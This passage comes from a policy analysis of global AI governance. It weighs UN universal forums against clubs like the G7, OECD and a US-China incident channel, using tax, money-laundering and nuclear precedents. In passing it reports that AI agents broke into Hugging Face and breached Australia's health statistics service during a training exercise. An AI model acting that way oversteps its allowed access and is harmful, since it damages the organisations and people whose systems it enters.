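Nigeria then led the UN's African Group in taking the subject to the General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 111 to 46, with 10 abstentions, to start work on a UN framework convention on tax. A year later it approved the terms of reference by 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions. EU members, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, abstained. The nine opponents included the United Kingdom, Japan, Argentina and the United States, which walked out of the negotiations in February 2025.

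The remaining countries are negotiating a convention and two protocols, one on income from cross-border services and the other on tax disputes. They have until late 2027 to send the texts to the UN General Assembly. Moving the talks to the UN has given developing countries a negotiating mandate and put one of their main complaints, the taxation of services, near the top of the agenda. It has not yet brought them any revenue, and the United States, where many of the largest companies are based, has left the talks.

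The OECD route has also had problems. The Pillar One treaty cannot take effect without the United States, which has not ratified it. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the minimum tax, and the Inclusive Framework accepted a version of that exemption in January 2026. The G7 countries had settled the outline before the framework's more than 130 other members considered it, which is good evidence that countries can join a club on an equal footing and still have less influence than its most powerful members.

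The comparison with AI holds in some respects and fails in others:

| | International tax | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from clubs | Built into treaties and national laws | Mostly voluntary principles and codes |
| How the UN work began | By vote, against rich countries' opposition | Without a vote |
| What UN talks can produce | A convention and two protocols | A co-chairs' summary and "common understandings" |
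| What developing countries control | Taxes on business in their territory | Access to their markets and minerals, but little computing power |

The most important difference between tax and frontier AI is in what developing countries control. A group of them could sign a tax convention and apply it among themselves, even without the United States. They could also agree on terms for buying AI systems or protecting the workers who label training data. But a convention among countries with no frontier developers would do little to change how companies elsewhere train their models.

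### What equal votes can achieve

On paper, the G77 could pass any General Assembly resolution alone. The most important questions need two-thirds of the votes cast, which is 129 if all 193 members vote, and the bloc has 134 members. This gives considerable formal power to countries that individually have very little influence over AI. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6% of the American total.

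The bloc used some of this power in the negotiations on resolution 79/325. Kenya negotiated on the bloc's behalf for eight months, with Oweke as lead negotiator. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said the challenge was to ensure that the Global South was "not a spectator in the AI revolution", according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*.

When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq listed the G77's priorities in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). Capacity-building came first, followed by a meaningful part in nominating Panel members, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both institutions. The G77 got capacity gaps onto the Dialogue's list of topics and secured one of the two co-chair positions for a developing country. It did less well on outcome and continuity, obtaining only a co-chairs'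 summary and one further session.

During the preparations for Geneva, the G77 asked the co-chairs on 8 April 2026 to include the environmental impact of AI, because data centres use energy and water and much of the mining for AI hardware takes place in the Global South. It also wanted more on jobs, finance and the accountability of technology companies. On 13 May it complained that none of the four proposed themes covered the environment. The co-chairs kept the four themes and did not include the environment among the areas of convergence they identified afterwards, though delegates could still raise it. The G77 has more than two-thirds of UN members, each with an equal vote, but it could not use that majority because the co-chairs' choice of themes was not put to a vote.

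A vote also has limited effect on governments that reject international control of AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that President Trump told the Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Companies can also stay outside the UN process. President Lula of Brazil accused a handful of them of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

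Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the Geneva process cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that it can strengthen other countries' collective position, for example through shared safety baselines. That seems about right, since joint bargaining gives weak states some influence over topics and wording, though much less over what the strongest states do.

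Cai and Guan are more sceptical about the value of seats alone. They argue that adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy, but enabling them to evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy and get computing power is much harder. They also doubt that the Global South will act as a single bloc, because its members' capabilities and interests differ so much.

### Where the speeches part ways

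The speeches at the UN in September 2026 support that doubt. Many speakers from developing countries wanted a greater role in AI, but they had different ideas about how to use that role.

Pakistan came closest to combining the concerns of the clubs with those of the G77. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that people must stay in control of AI and limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. He took calls to slow frontier development seriously, but said that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he worried that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held the rest back. He wanted the whole subject dealt with in open forums under the UN, with universal participation.

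This fear is reasonable for a country that imports its advanced models. A rule that stops new training runs would leave a few companies with very capable systems and most countries with none. Dar's objection would be weaker if a slowdown came with guaranteed access to models that had passed safety tests.

Nigeria was less interested in slowing down. Vice-President Kashim Shettima said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". NigerianEye's *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria’s UNGA address* (2026) quotes his comparison of AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. The comparison suits misuse better than loss of control, since a knife does not act on its own. In the same speech, Shettima demanded at least two permanent Security Council seats for Africa, with a veto for as long as the veto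 exists. Nigeria evidently wants a better position in unequal bodies as well as equal votes elsewhere.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them. A country with India's market and engineers can expect to do reasonably well without common rules, and may see detailed ones as a constraint. It still benefits from universal membership, because a seat lets it resist rules as well as propose them.

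President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed early regulation, arguing that government control over innovation would give some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered limited liability to companies that use AI agents, along with tax incentives. Türkiye, which is outside the G77, took almost the opposite position and called for a UN convention on AI.

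A government can therefore argue for including everyone without committing itself to global rules. The Global Center on AI Governance, an African research group, made a similar distinction before the Dialogue. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, it preferred a collection of good practices and flexible frameworks to detailed, prescriptive rules, so that African countries could adapt the guidance.

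The G77 can speak for all its members only on points that none of them strongly opposes. In its statements at the January, April, May and July 2026 meetings, it emphasised finance, technology transfer, skills and access. It supported human oversight but did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control. On 8 May it also described control of AI as concentrated in a few countries and companies "mainly from the North". That wording is convenient for China, which supports the bloc's positions and has the world's second-largest AI industry.

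Developing countries care more about frontier risk than these statements suggest. Most of the statements predate the break-in at Hugging Face. On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the summit, Mottley agreed that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed shared regional pools of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

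Cai and Guan place Caribbean states among those that mainly adapt to institutions built by others. The Bridgetown example suggests that a small state can do more with a willing partner. But that partner was Guterres, who had been campaigning for a safety framework since at least September, so he may have shaped the agenda as much as Barbados did.

### Several routes at once

El Salvador has both promoted a universal forum and joined a club, the American-led Pax Silica. Its ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the Global Dialogue and described it to reporters as a universal forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

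Co-chairing the Dialogue gave El Salvador, a country of about six million people, unusual influence over themes and wording, but no chips or investment. Pax Silica offers a chance of both, and closer relations with Washington. El Salvador would gain little by turning down either membership to be consistent. Pakistan has made a similar choice, but with China. In one speech, Dar praised universal forums and highlighted his country's role as a founder of China's new AI organisation.

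Such hedging is sensible for each country but hurts the G77 as a group, because its main asset is its numbers. If members can get computing power or investment by dealing separately with Washington or Beijing, they have less reason to hold out together for better terms at the UN, and each member that leaves the common position weakens it for the others.

### The cost of taking part

Every state has a seat in a universal forum, but not every state can send enough delegates to follow all the sessions. In its April statement, the G77 reminded the co-chairs that many of its delegations were small and asked them not to hold sessions at the same time. It also asked for an update on the travel support that resolution 79/325 had encouraged, whether there would be interpretation, and how delegations would register to speak.

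Time is scarce even for delegations that can afford to come. If each of the 163 national delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have lasted just over eight hours, more than two-thirds of a two-day meeting at the UN's normal six hours a day. The G77 asked in a single statement for a longer session of government speeches and more time with the scientists, but it is hard to provide both in two days.

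Much of the work also happens before the main event. The bloc made statements at preparatory meetings in New York in January, in April and twice in May. At a small mission there, the same two or three diplomats may cover AI, climate, debt and peacekeeping.

Developing states usually reduce these costs by bargaining jointly. Uruguay could speak for 134 countries in 2026, and Kenya had negotiated for them the year before. A government that sends nobody still has its general interests represented, but it depends on another country's diplomats to notice when its own position differs. A Caribbean state worried about rogue agents attacking its banks, for example, would have heard nothing about such agents in the speech delivered on its behalf in Geneva.

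For a poor country, taking part in one properly funded universal forum would probably cost less than joining half a dozen clubs. A country that wanted a voice in every club would have to pay fees, meet entry conditions and follow a summit whose host keeps changing. At present, poor countries have to deal with both universal forums and clubs.

### Whom governments speak for

Giving governments a say over AI is not enough to give one to the people it affects. A foreign ministry may represent its police force's interest in facial recognition more faithfully than the interests of the people being watched. The Global Network Initiative points out that hierarchies of power exist within nations as well as between them, and putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not remove these hierarchies.

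The negotiations on resolution 79/325 showed this tension. An early revision proposed that an independent committee help oversee the selection of Panel members and that the Dialogue be fully open to groups outside government. By June 2025, the next revision had given states more control over appointments and limited outside groups to a single plenary segment, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). CADE reports that more than 1,000 of these groups still took part in Geneva, but the Global Network Initiative found that high-level officials largely set the terms.

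The G77 wanted governments to lead. It asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to the results (G77 statement of 13 January). This was reasonable, because large companies and well-funded Western organisations can send people to meetings more easily than a village cooperative in Malawi can. A process open to everyone who can afford to attend could leave poor countries worse off than one run by states.

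Exclusive clubs also leave people unrepresented. At the G7 summit in Évian, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. A democratically elected G7 government answers to its own voters, who do not include Kenyans or Bangladeshis. Someone in a country with an authoritarian government may therefore have no effective representative in either a UN body or a club.

The bloc's language on sovereignty makes this harder to correct. The G77 regularly asks for respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", which can protect both a government that wants its own rules for AI in farming and one that wants to monitor its critics. The G77 named surveillance as a concern in May, but delegates hardly discussed it in Geneva two months later.

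## Inclusiveness against the ability to act on frontier risks

Broad membership makes an agreement on frontier risks harder for governments to dismiss as the project of a few rich states, and extends it to more of the places where someone might build or misuse a dangerous model. But the agreement is usually slower to reach and weaker, and including every country does little good if they cannot agree on anything demanding. How much this matters depends on how many countries have to change what they do before the danger falls, which varies greatly among frontier risks.

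### Group size

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the classic account of why groups struggle to provide shared benefits. Everyone enjoys a benefit such as clean air whether or not they helped pay for it, so each member is tempted to leave the cost to the others. Small groups have less of this problem, because members notice who is not contributing and because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole benefit itself.

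Suppose, with invented figures, that preventing one kind of AI accident costs $10 billion and avoids $100 billion in expected losses. If two countries would share the losses equally, prevention saves each of them $50 billion, so either would pay the whole cost alone. If 193 countries would share them equally, prevention saves each about $0.5 billion, so none would pay alone. But if one of the 193 would suffer a fifth of the losses, prevention saves that country $20 billion, and it has reason to pay the whole cost even if the others pay nothing. The United States and China may be in that position with some frontier risks, so Olson's argument does not imply that a world of 193 states will do nothing.

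Miles Kahler was less pessimistic about large groups in *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992). In many large post-war institutions, a few great powers had done the real bargaining. When smaller states demanded a bigger part, as in the UN talks on the law of the sea, negotiators managed the numbers through methods such as committees and blocs with a common spokesman.

Agreement can get harder as a group grows because each pair of states may have differences to reconcile, and a group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form one pair, the seven G7 countries form 21, and the 193 UN members form 18,528. If 134 of the 193 negotiate as one party, as the G77 tries to do, the meeting has only 60 parties and 1,770 pairs. The bloc's members must first reconcile differences across 8,911 pairs of their own, so the total falls only to 10,681, but they can do that work among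 themselves before the meeting starts.

Counting pairs of states exaggerates the difficulty, because most pairs have no particular dispute over AI. Trade talks provide a rough check. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The number of parties rose nearly sevenfold, the number of pairs 45-fold and the time about elevenfold. The later round also covered services, patents and farming, so its larger membership explains only part of the extra time.

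### Breadth and depth

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that an organisation will usually reach deeper cooperation if it starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits the others gradually, in order of willingness, than if it starts with every state. In this debate, the depth of an agreement is how far it makes its members change their behaviour, and its breadth is how many states belong to it.

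Suppose five governments are deciding how many days of outside testing a developer must allow before it releases a frontier model. The most they would accept is 90, 90, 60, 30 and 10 days. If all members must follow the same rule and nobody can force a state to join, the least willing member limits the requirement to 10 days.

| Members | Common rule | Total days of testing, common rule | Total days, each at its own limit |
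|---|---|---|---|
| Two keenest states | 90 days | 180 | 180 |
| Three | 60 days | 180 | 240 |
| Four | 30 days | 120 | 270 |
| All five | 10 days | 50 | 280 |

Under a common rule, going from two members to five cuts the total from 180 days to 50. Similarly, according to Cihon and colleagues, the negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for national pledges with few legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval. This weakened the agreement for every member in order to include one large emitter, the United States, which later left.

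The last column of the table illustrates Michael Gilligan's reply in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Gilligan showed that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If each can take on a different obligation, the reluctant fifth state adds its ten days without reducing the others' commitments. Real treaties do vary obligations, as when the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

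Different obligations for different countries would suit AI in some ways. A country with frontier developers could promise testing before release, while a country with none could promise to report incidents and secure its data centres against theft, and neither promise would weaken the other.

Gilligan's argument applies less well when the least careful country determines everyone's safety. When one country cuts its carbon emissions, the climate benefits whatever its neighbours do. But a dangerous model from the country with ten days of testing could reach users in the other four within hours, and developers might move there to avoid the longer wait. Governments may also refuse to keep a strict rule while a rival has a lax one, which would bring back the pressure for a common rule. This pressure may be weaker than companies often suggest. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September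 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Cihon and colleagues apply the same dilemma to proposals for a central AI organisation. They expect that such a body would have to either limit its membership to keep its rules strict or loosen its rules to attract wide participation. They also expect negotiations to be slow when a few states have a much larger stake in a technology than the rest, and when states and companies differ greatly in what they know. Both conditions fit frontier AI. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

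They also worry that a central body could be brittle. If companies captured it or it could not adapt, it might block better attempts for years, which they consider worse than having many separate forums. But a central body would also be cheaper for poor countries to follow and harder for powerful countries to play off against rival institutions. The paper dates from 2020, before governments argued about loss of control at summits, and is more about the number of institutions than the number of states in each. A central body could be a club, but most of the paper's reasons for expecting delay apply more strongly when every state is a member.

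When Anthropic's Dario Amodei addressed the Security Council, he proposed the opposite order from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. According to Roytburg, he wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, then build ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then add a global alert system. This plan starts broad and shallow and deepens later. It excludes no country, but every reluctant state is already a member when the hardest step, verification, begins, and can resist it.

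### Ninety per cent of the computing power

The United States and China could in principle reach most of the hardware on which companies train frontier models. The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Combining these shares with the number of pairs gives a crude comparison of coverage and difficulty.

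| Group | Pairs of states | Share of this computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1 | About 90% |
| G7 | 21 | At least 75%, at most 85% |
| G7 and China | 28 | At least 90% |
| GPAI's 46 member countries | 1,035 | At least 75%, at most 85% |
| All 193 UN members | 18,528 | About 100% |

The G7 can cover at most 85%, because China, which holds 15%, is not a member. Its actual coverage is lower, because its other six members do not hold all of the remaining 10%. GPAI has far more members than the G7 but the same ceiling, because China is not a member of it either. Adding China to the G7 would create seven more pairs and add 15 points of coverage. No other enlargement would add as much coverage per additional pair, but this measure ignores how hard those seven pairs would be to reconcile.

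Computing power is an imperfect measure of who has to agree, partly because a machine's users may be in another country. In November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on chips in overseas data centres because Chinese organisations can rent time on them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Estimates of the largest machines also depend partly on what their owners disclose, and they leave out many smaller machines.

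A country can matter without having much computing power. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines needed to print them, yet neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would appear important in the table. A country with many data centres that serve chatbots may also have no company able to train a frontier model.

Some dangerous AI tools need little computing power. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (Adan), written for the research organisation GovAI shortly before the Bletchley summit, gives the example of biological design tools, which people might use to develop weapons. Many countries may already have the resources to build harmful ones, and a single government that fails to stop their publication could endanger everyone.

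Capabilities also spread as training methods improve and companies release models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that during the July attack on the company, safeguards on closed American models prevented it from using them to defend itself, so it used an open model from China. The open model was useful to the defenders because it had fewer restrictions, but an attacker could have downloaded it just as easily.

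As more countries become able to host a dangerous AI system, an agreement between two of them protects the rest less. Suppose each capable country had a 1% chance each year of letting such a system loose, independently of the others. With two capable countries, the chance of at least one release in a year is about 2%. With 20 it is 18%, and with 50 it is nearly 40%. If the first two countries halved their own risk, the 50-country figure would hardly change. A small group is therefore most useful for the newest models, in the months or years before others catch up, when it can test them and repair the weaknesses they expose.

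### What clubs and the UN have delivered

If small groups act more easily, their record on AI should be better than the UN's. By late 2026, small groups had produced company promises at the Seoul summit, a network of government testing institutes and the G7's reporting framework, while the UN had created two new institutions.

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risk, and the number later rose to 20. They were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By the end of that year, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the 12, so take-up was weakest in China, the country whose participation would add most to a Western club.

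A company can rewrite its safety framework without any government's permission, though this has become harder in some places. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and EU law requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Legislatures gave these requirements legal force, but the promises companies made at a two-day summit probably helped make such laws seem feasible, since companies could hardly call impossible what they had already agreed to do.

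The network of AI safety institutes followed within six months of the Seoul summit. The EU and nine countries, including Kenya, attended its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and by July 2025 it had completed three joint testing exercises, the last on AI agents. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. They still test models for dangerous capabilities, but the network cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

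Access depends instead on arrangements between companies and individual governments. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing and gives the institute's parent agency only a consultative role, so it is unclear whether this early access will be linked to the institute's agreements.

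The G7's reporting framework has gained 12 organisations since its first round in 2025. It has outlasted two changes in the G7's priorities, perhaps because OECD staff run it and companies find a published report useful when dealing with customers.

The UN started more slowly. The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members 17 months after world leaders agreed to create it. Most of that time went to agreeing on the rules and choosing the members, which governments do not have to repeat for each incident. The Panel has since worked quickly, and published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in ten weeks after the attack.

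| Output | Take-up | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 20 companies signed; 12 had published frameworks by the end of 2025 | Voluntary, with some similar duties now in law |
| Network of safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at launch; three joint tests by July 2025 | Active under a new name |
| Hiroshima reporting (2025) | 31 organisations | Active under a revised framework, without outside checks |
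| Scientific Panel (2025) | 40 members; one preliminary report and one brief by September 2026 | Members serve until early 2029 |
| Global Dialogue (2025) | 163 national delegations at the first session | One more session, in May 2027 |

On this record, clubs have been better at securing cooperation from the companies that build frontier models. The UN has produced no promise from a developer and no test of a model, but it has produced an account of frontier risk from scientists of every region. Participants in the Brookings dialogue thought the account had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Several also called the Geneva meeting the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract (Tanner and colleagues).

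None of these figures measures safety. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many other incidents the same promises prevented. Clubs also don't deserve all the credit for what happened, because their members host the companies. A universal body that included a willing American government might have obtained the same promises, and a club without the United States probably could not have.

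### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, began to discuss its risks in the smallest possible international forum, one with two members. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Roytburg reports that when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

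The leaders adopted a version of this idea at their Washington summit on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces almost the same text from China's State Council. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

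The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed on the term, while the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is probably one of style, because Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in general. But if the term meant only the most powerful systems, the American version would cover far fewer incidents. That ambiguity would be awkward for an official who had to decide at night whether an accident with an ordinary model was reportable.

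The public statements leave out most of what such an official would need to know. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they do not specify who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

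*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a policy proposal that predates the agreement, argues that existing links, such as the Beijing–Washington hotline and the telephone line between the two defence ministries, fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Bessent has promised prompt warnings, which addresses speed in principle, but the September texts contain nothing on the other three. A channel also depends on developers telling their own governments about accidents, because otherwise those governments have nothing to pass on.

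The agreement places no limit on what companies may build and requires no testing before release. Bessent said he expected the November talks to cover human authority over important decisions and checks on advanced systems, but China's public summary listed neither. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working.

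At the same Shenzhen gathering, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A two-country arrangement suits both positions because the United States can cooperate on accidents without accepting anything it would call global governance, and China can present itself as responsible. This helps explain why they agreed within days in September on something the UN had not attempted. It is also a reason to expect little more, since neither government gave up anything it wanted to keep.

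The US-China channel covers the two countries with 90% of the computing power, but the victims of an accident may live anywhere. The breach of Australia's health statistics service in June, for example, happened during one of OpenAI's own training and evaluation exercises. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. Australia would have received no warning through that channel. As a close American ally, it could expect a call from Washington, but a country with poor relations with both powers could not.

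### Inviting the Global South early or late

Adan gives three reasons for talking first in small groups but argues that the case is weaker than policymakers tend to think. A few similar countries can agree faster. The risks come mainly from states that host leading developers, so agreement among those states may be enough for now. Rules that start in a small group can also spread later, as the EU's data protection law did.

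The first two points fit the arithmetic above, at least for models that only a handful of companies can train. The evidence for the third is weaker. The global minimum tax, another of Adan's examples, spread to more than 130 countries, but the G7 later exempted American companies from much of it. Chatham House finds that the EU's influence on other countries' laws has not yet extended to AI, partly because governments are more interested in attracting investment than in copying regulation.

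Adan's main reply is that countries that cannot build dangerous systems today may be able to in a few years, and their governments will then have to enforce rules that others wrote. If early talks treat the spread of technology mainly as a danger, states that want technology for development may never accept the result. Pakistan expressed these states' suspicion when it warned the Security Council about gatekeeping.

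The historical examples are less persuasive. Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD countries negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011 as projects that faltered because they excluded developing countries. Exclusion did cause resentment, but both agreements failed mainly because of opposition from rich countries' own governments and voters. The investment agreement collapsed after its negotiators fell out and France withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement after Europeans protested over internet freedom.

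Adan also predicted that excluded countries would be open to joining a rival coalition, and mentioned China's plans for an AI study group among the BRICS countries. Three years later, China founded its World AI Cooperation Organization without any major Western democracy. The prediction looks successful, but China might well have founded the organisation anyway, and two of the other founders already had seats in GPAI.

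Another argument for early inclusion is that outsiders know things the leading developers do not. Workers in the Global South label much of the data that models depend on, and governments there have seen kinds of fraud and abuse that Western testers may not think to look for. This is a good reason to include particular experts and institutes, as with Kenya's place in the testing network. It is a weaker reason to have 193 governments negotiate every safeguard, because most of them would be no better able than the original members to judge whether it worked.

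Inviting countries late harms some agreements more than others. If the United States and China wanted to pause training above a certain level, asking Malawi to help design the pause would add little to its effect. Stopping the publication of dangerous biological tools would eventually require laws and trained officials in nearly every country, and people who had helped to draft the rules would have more reason to enforce them. Excluded countries also have a claim in fairness to be heard on both subjects because the consequences would reach them, even where their participation would slow the agreement.

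### Waiting for a crisis

Small and large groups alike may be unable to agree on binding rules in normal times. Chatham House argues that a substantial and lasting system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly hurt politicians more than cooperating. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, so it has little reason to accept international limits on them. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights and training processes, which makes promises hard to verify. Countries that depend on both for technology are reluctant to press either.

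The analysis adds that governments could hardly enforce an agreement even if they reached one. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the leading private laboratories spend in a week, according to Chatham House. Companies also hold most of the information about what their models can do, so governments may not agree on whether a danger is real, let alone on who should pay to reduce it.

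The incidents of summer 2026 were a partial test of this argument. Within about four months, governments held a Security Council briefing, signed a declaration in Paris and agreed on a channel between Washington and Beijing. That was more than they had done in the previous year, so the alarm had some effect, but none of these measures was binding. Either the theory is wrong or an attack that killed nobody was not serious enough to count as a crisis. The theory is difficult to refute because its defenders can always say that a worse crisis was needed.

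Nuclear history offers better evidence that a body with broad membership can act quickly. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a binding convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could affect them, and it entered into force the following month. The negotiation was fast despite the broad membership, a combination that is least expected under the theory of group size.

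But the convention is shallow. It commits governments to reporting accidents but not to running their reactors differently, and it leaves them considerable room to judge which releases are significant enough to report. Crises may help governments reach binding agreements, but they aren't always necessary. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 on the basis of scientific warnings about the ozone layer, two years after researchers reported the hole over Antarctica.

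Relying on an accident to prompt a treaty would be dangerous, because a serious loss of control might leave no chance to negotiate afterwards. Frightened governments can also write bad rules quickly. After Chernobyl, the drafters could build on guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985, when few governments were interested in making them binding. The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, published in February 2025, could serve as a similar starting point if a worse AI accident made governments want a treaty.

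## Ways to connect small groups with universal bodies

A treaty on reporting AI incidents that only the OECD's 38 members joined would leave out 155 of the UN's 193 states, and the victims of an accident could live in any of those 155. Governments have four main ways to connect a small group with the other states. They can start with a club and widen it, divide the work between small and universal bodies, form a coalition that any country may join, or have the UN coordinate the other forums' work.

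The four designs treat outsiders differently, as one example shows. The Scientific Panel warned that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss mobile payment scams in East Africa. Suppose AI agents start running such scams on a large scale, and Uganda, which is outside the G7, the OECD and GPAI, wants developers to test for this before they release a model.

### Starting small and widening

The OECD lets non-members adhere to its AI Principles, but only nine of the 47 adherents are non-members, and one of those is the EU. Uganda could ask to adhere to the Principles, which have covered deliberate misuse since the OECD added it in 2024. If Uganda wanted something more specific about scams, it would have to persuade the OECD's council, where only members vote.

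The G7 has a looser arrangement. In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that support the guiding principles and code of conduct the G7 had already finished. The group began with 49 countries and regions, and members don't have to sign a treaty.

Members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group can still raise new concerns. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* warns that criminal networks are using AI against Norwegians, and that digital fraud now earns more worldwide than the drug trade. The G7's 2023 list of risks does not name fraud. Norway can ask for it to be added, and so could Uganda, which is also in the group, but the seven G7 countries and the EU would decide.

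The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a club's rules can affect countries far outside it. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has 40 members, including two regional organisations. It writes standards, checks whether countries apply them and lists those that fall short. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts it among the most successful ventures of its kind. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council have accepted its standards, and banks tend to reduce their business with blacklisted countries. A 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that even the milder "grey list" cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

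More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), most of them through regional bodies. The FATF's members still control the agenda and can change it quickly. In October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, about 30 governments added terrorist financing to its mandate and issued eight recommendations on it, which banks almost everywhere eventually had to follow.

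Nigeria and South Africa were both on the FATF's grey list from February 2023 to October 2025. South Africa, an FATF member since 2003, took part in decisions on the standards. Nigeria belonged only to the West African regional body, so it had to apply rules that it could not vote on.

Joining later is different from helping to write the rules, even if every member has the same obligations. A latecomer usually has to accept or reject the whole text, as developing countries found when they joined the OECD's tax talks. The founders have already decided which harms count, and they can block changes if they are content with the existing rules. Their companies and ministries may also have spent years adapting to those rules, giving the founders a practical reason to resist changes.

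Good timing can reduce this disadvantage. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank capital, admitted Brazil, China, India and several other countries. It agreed the main parts of its next set of standards, Basel III, in 2010, so the new members took part in negotiating them. A club on AI could also admit new members before a planned revision.

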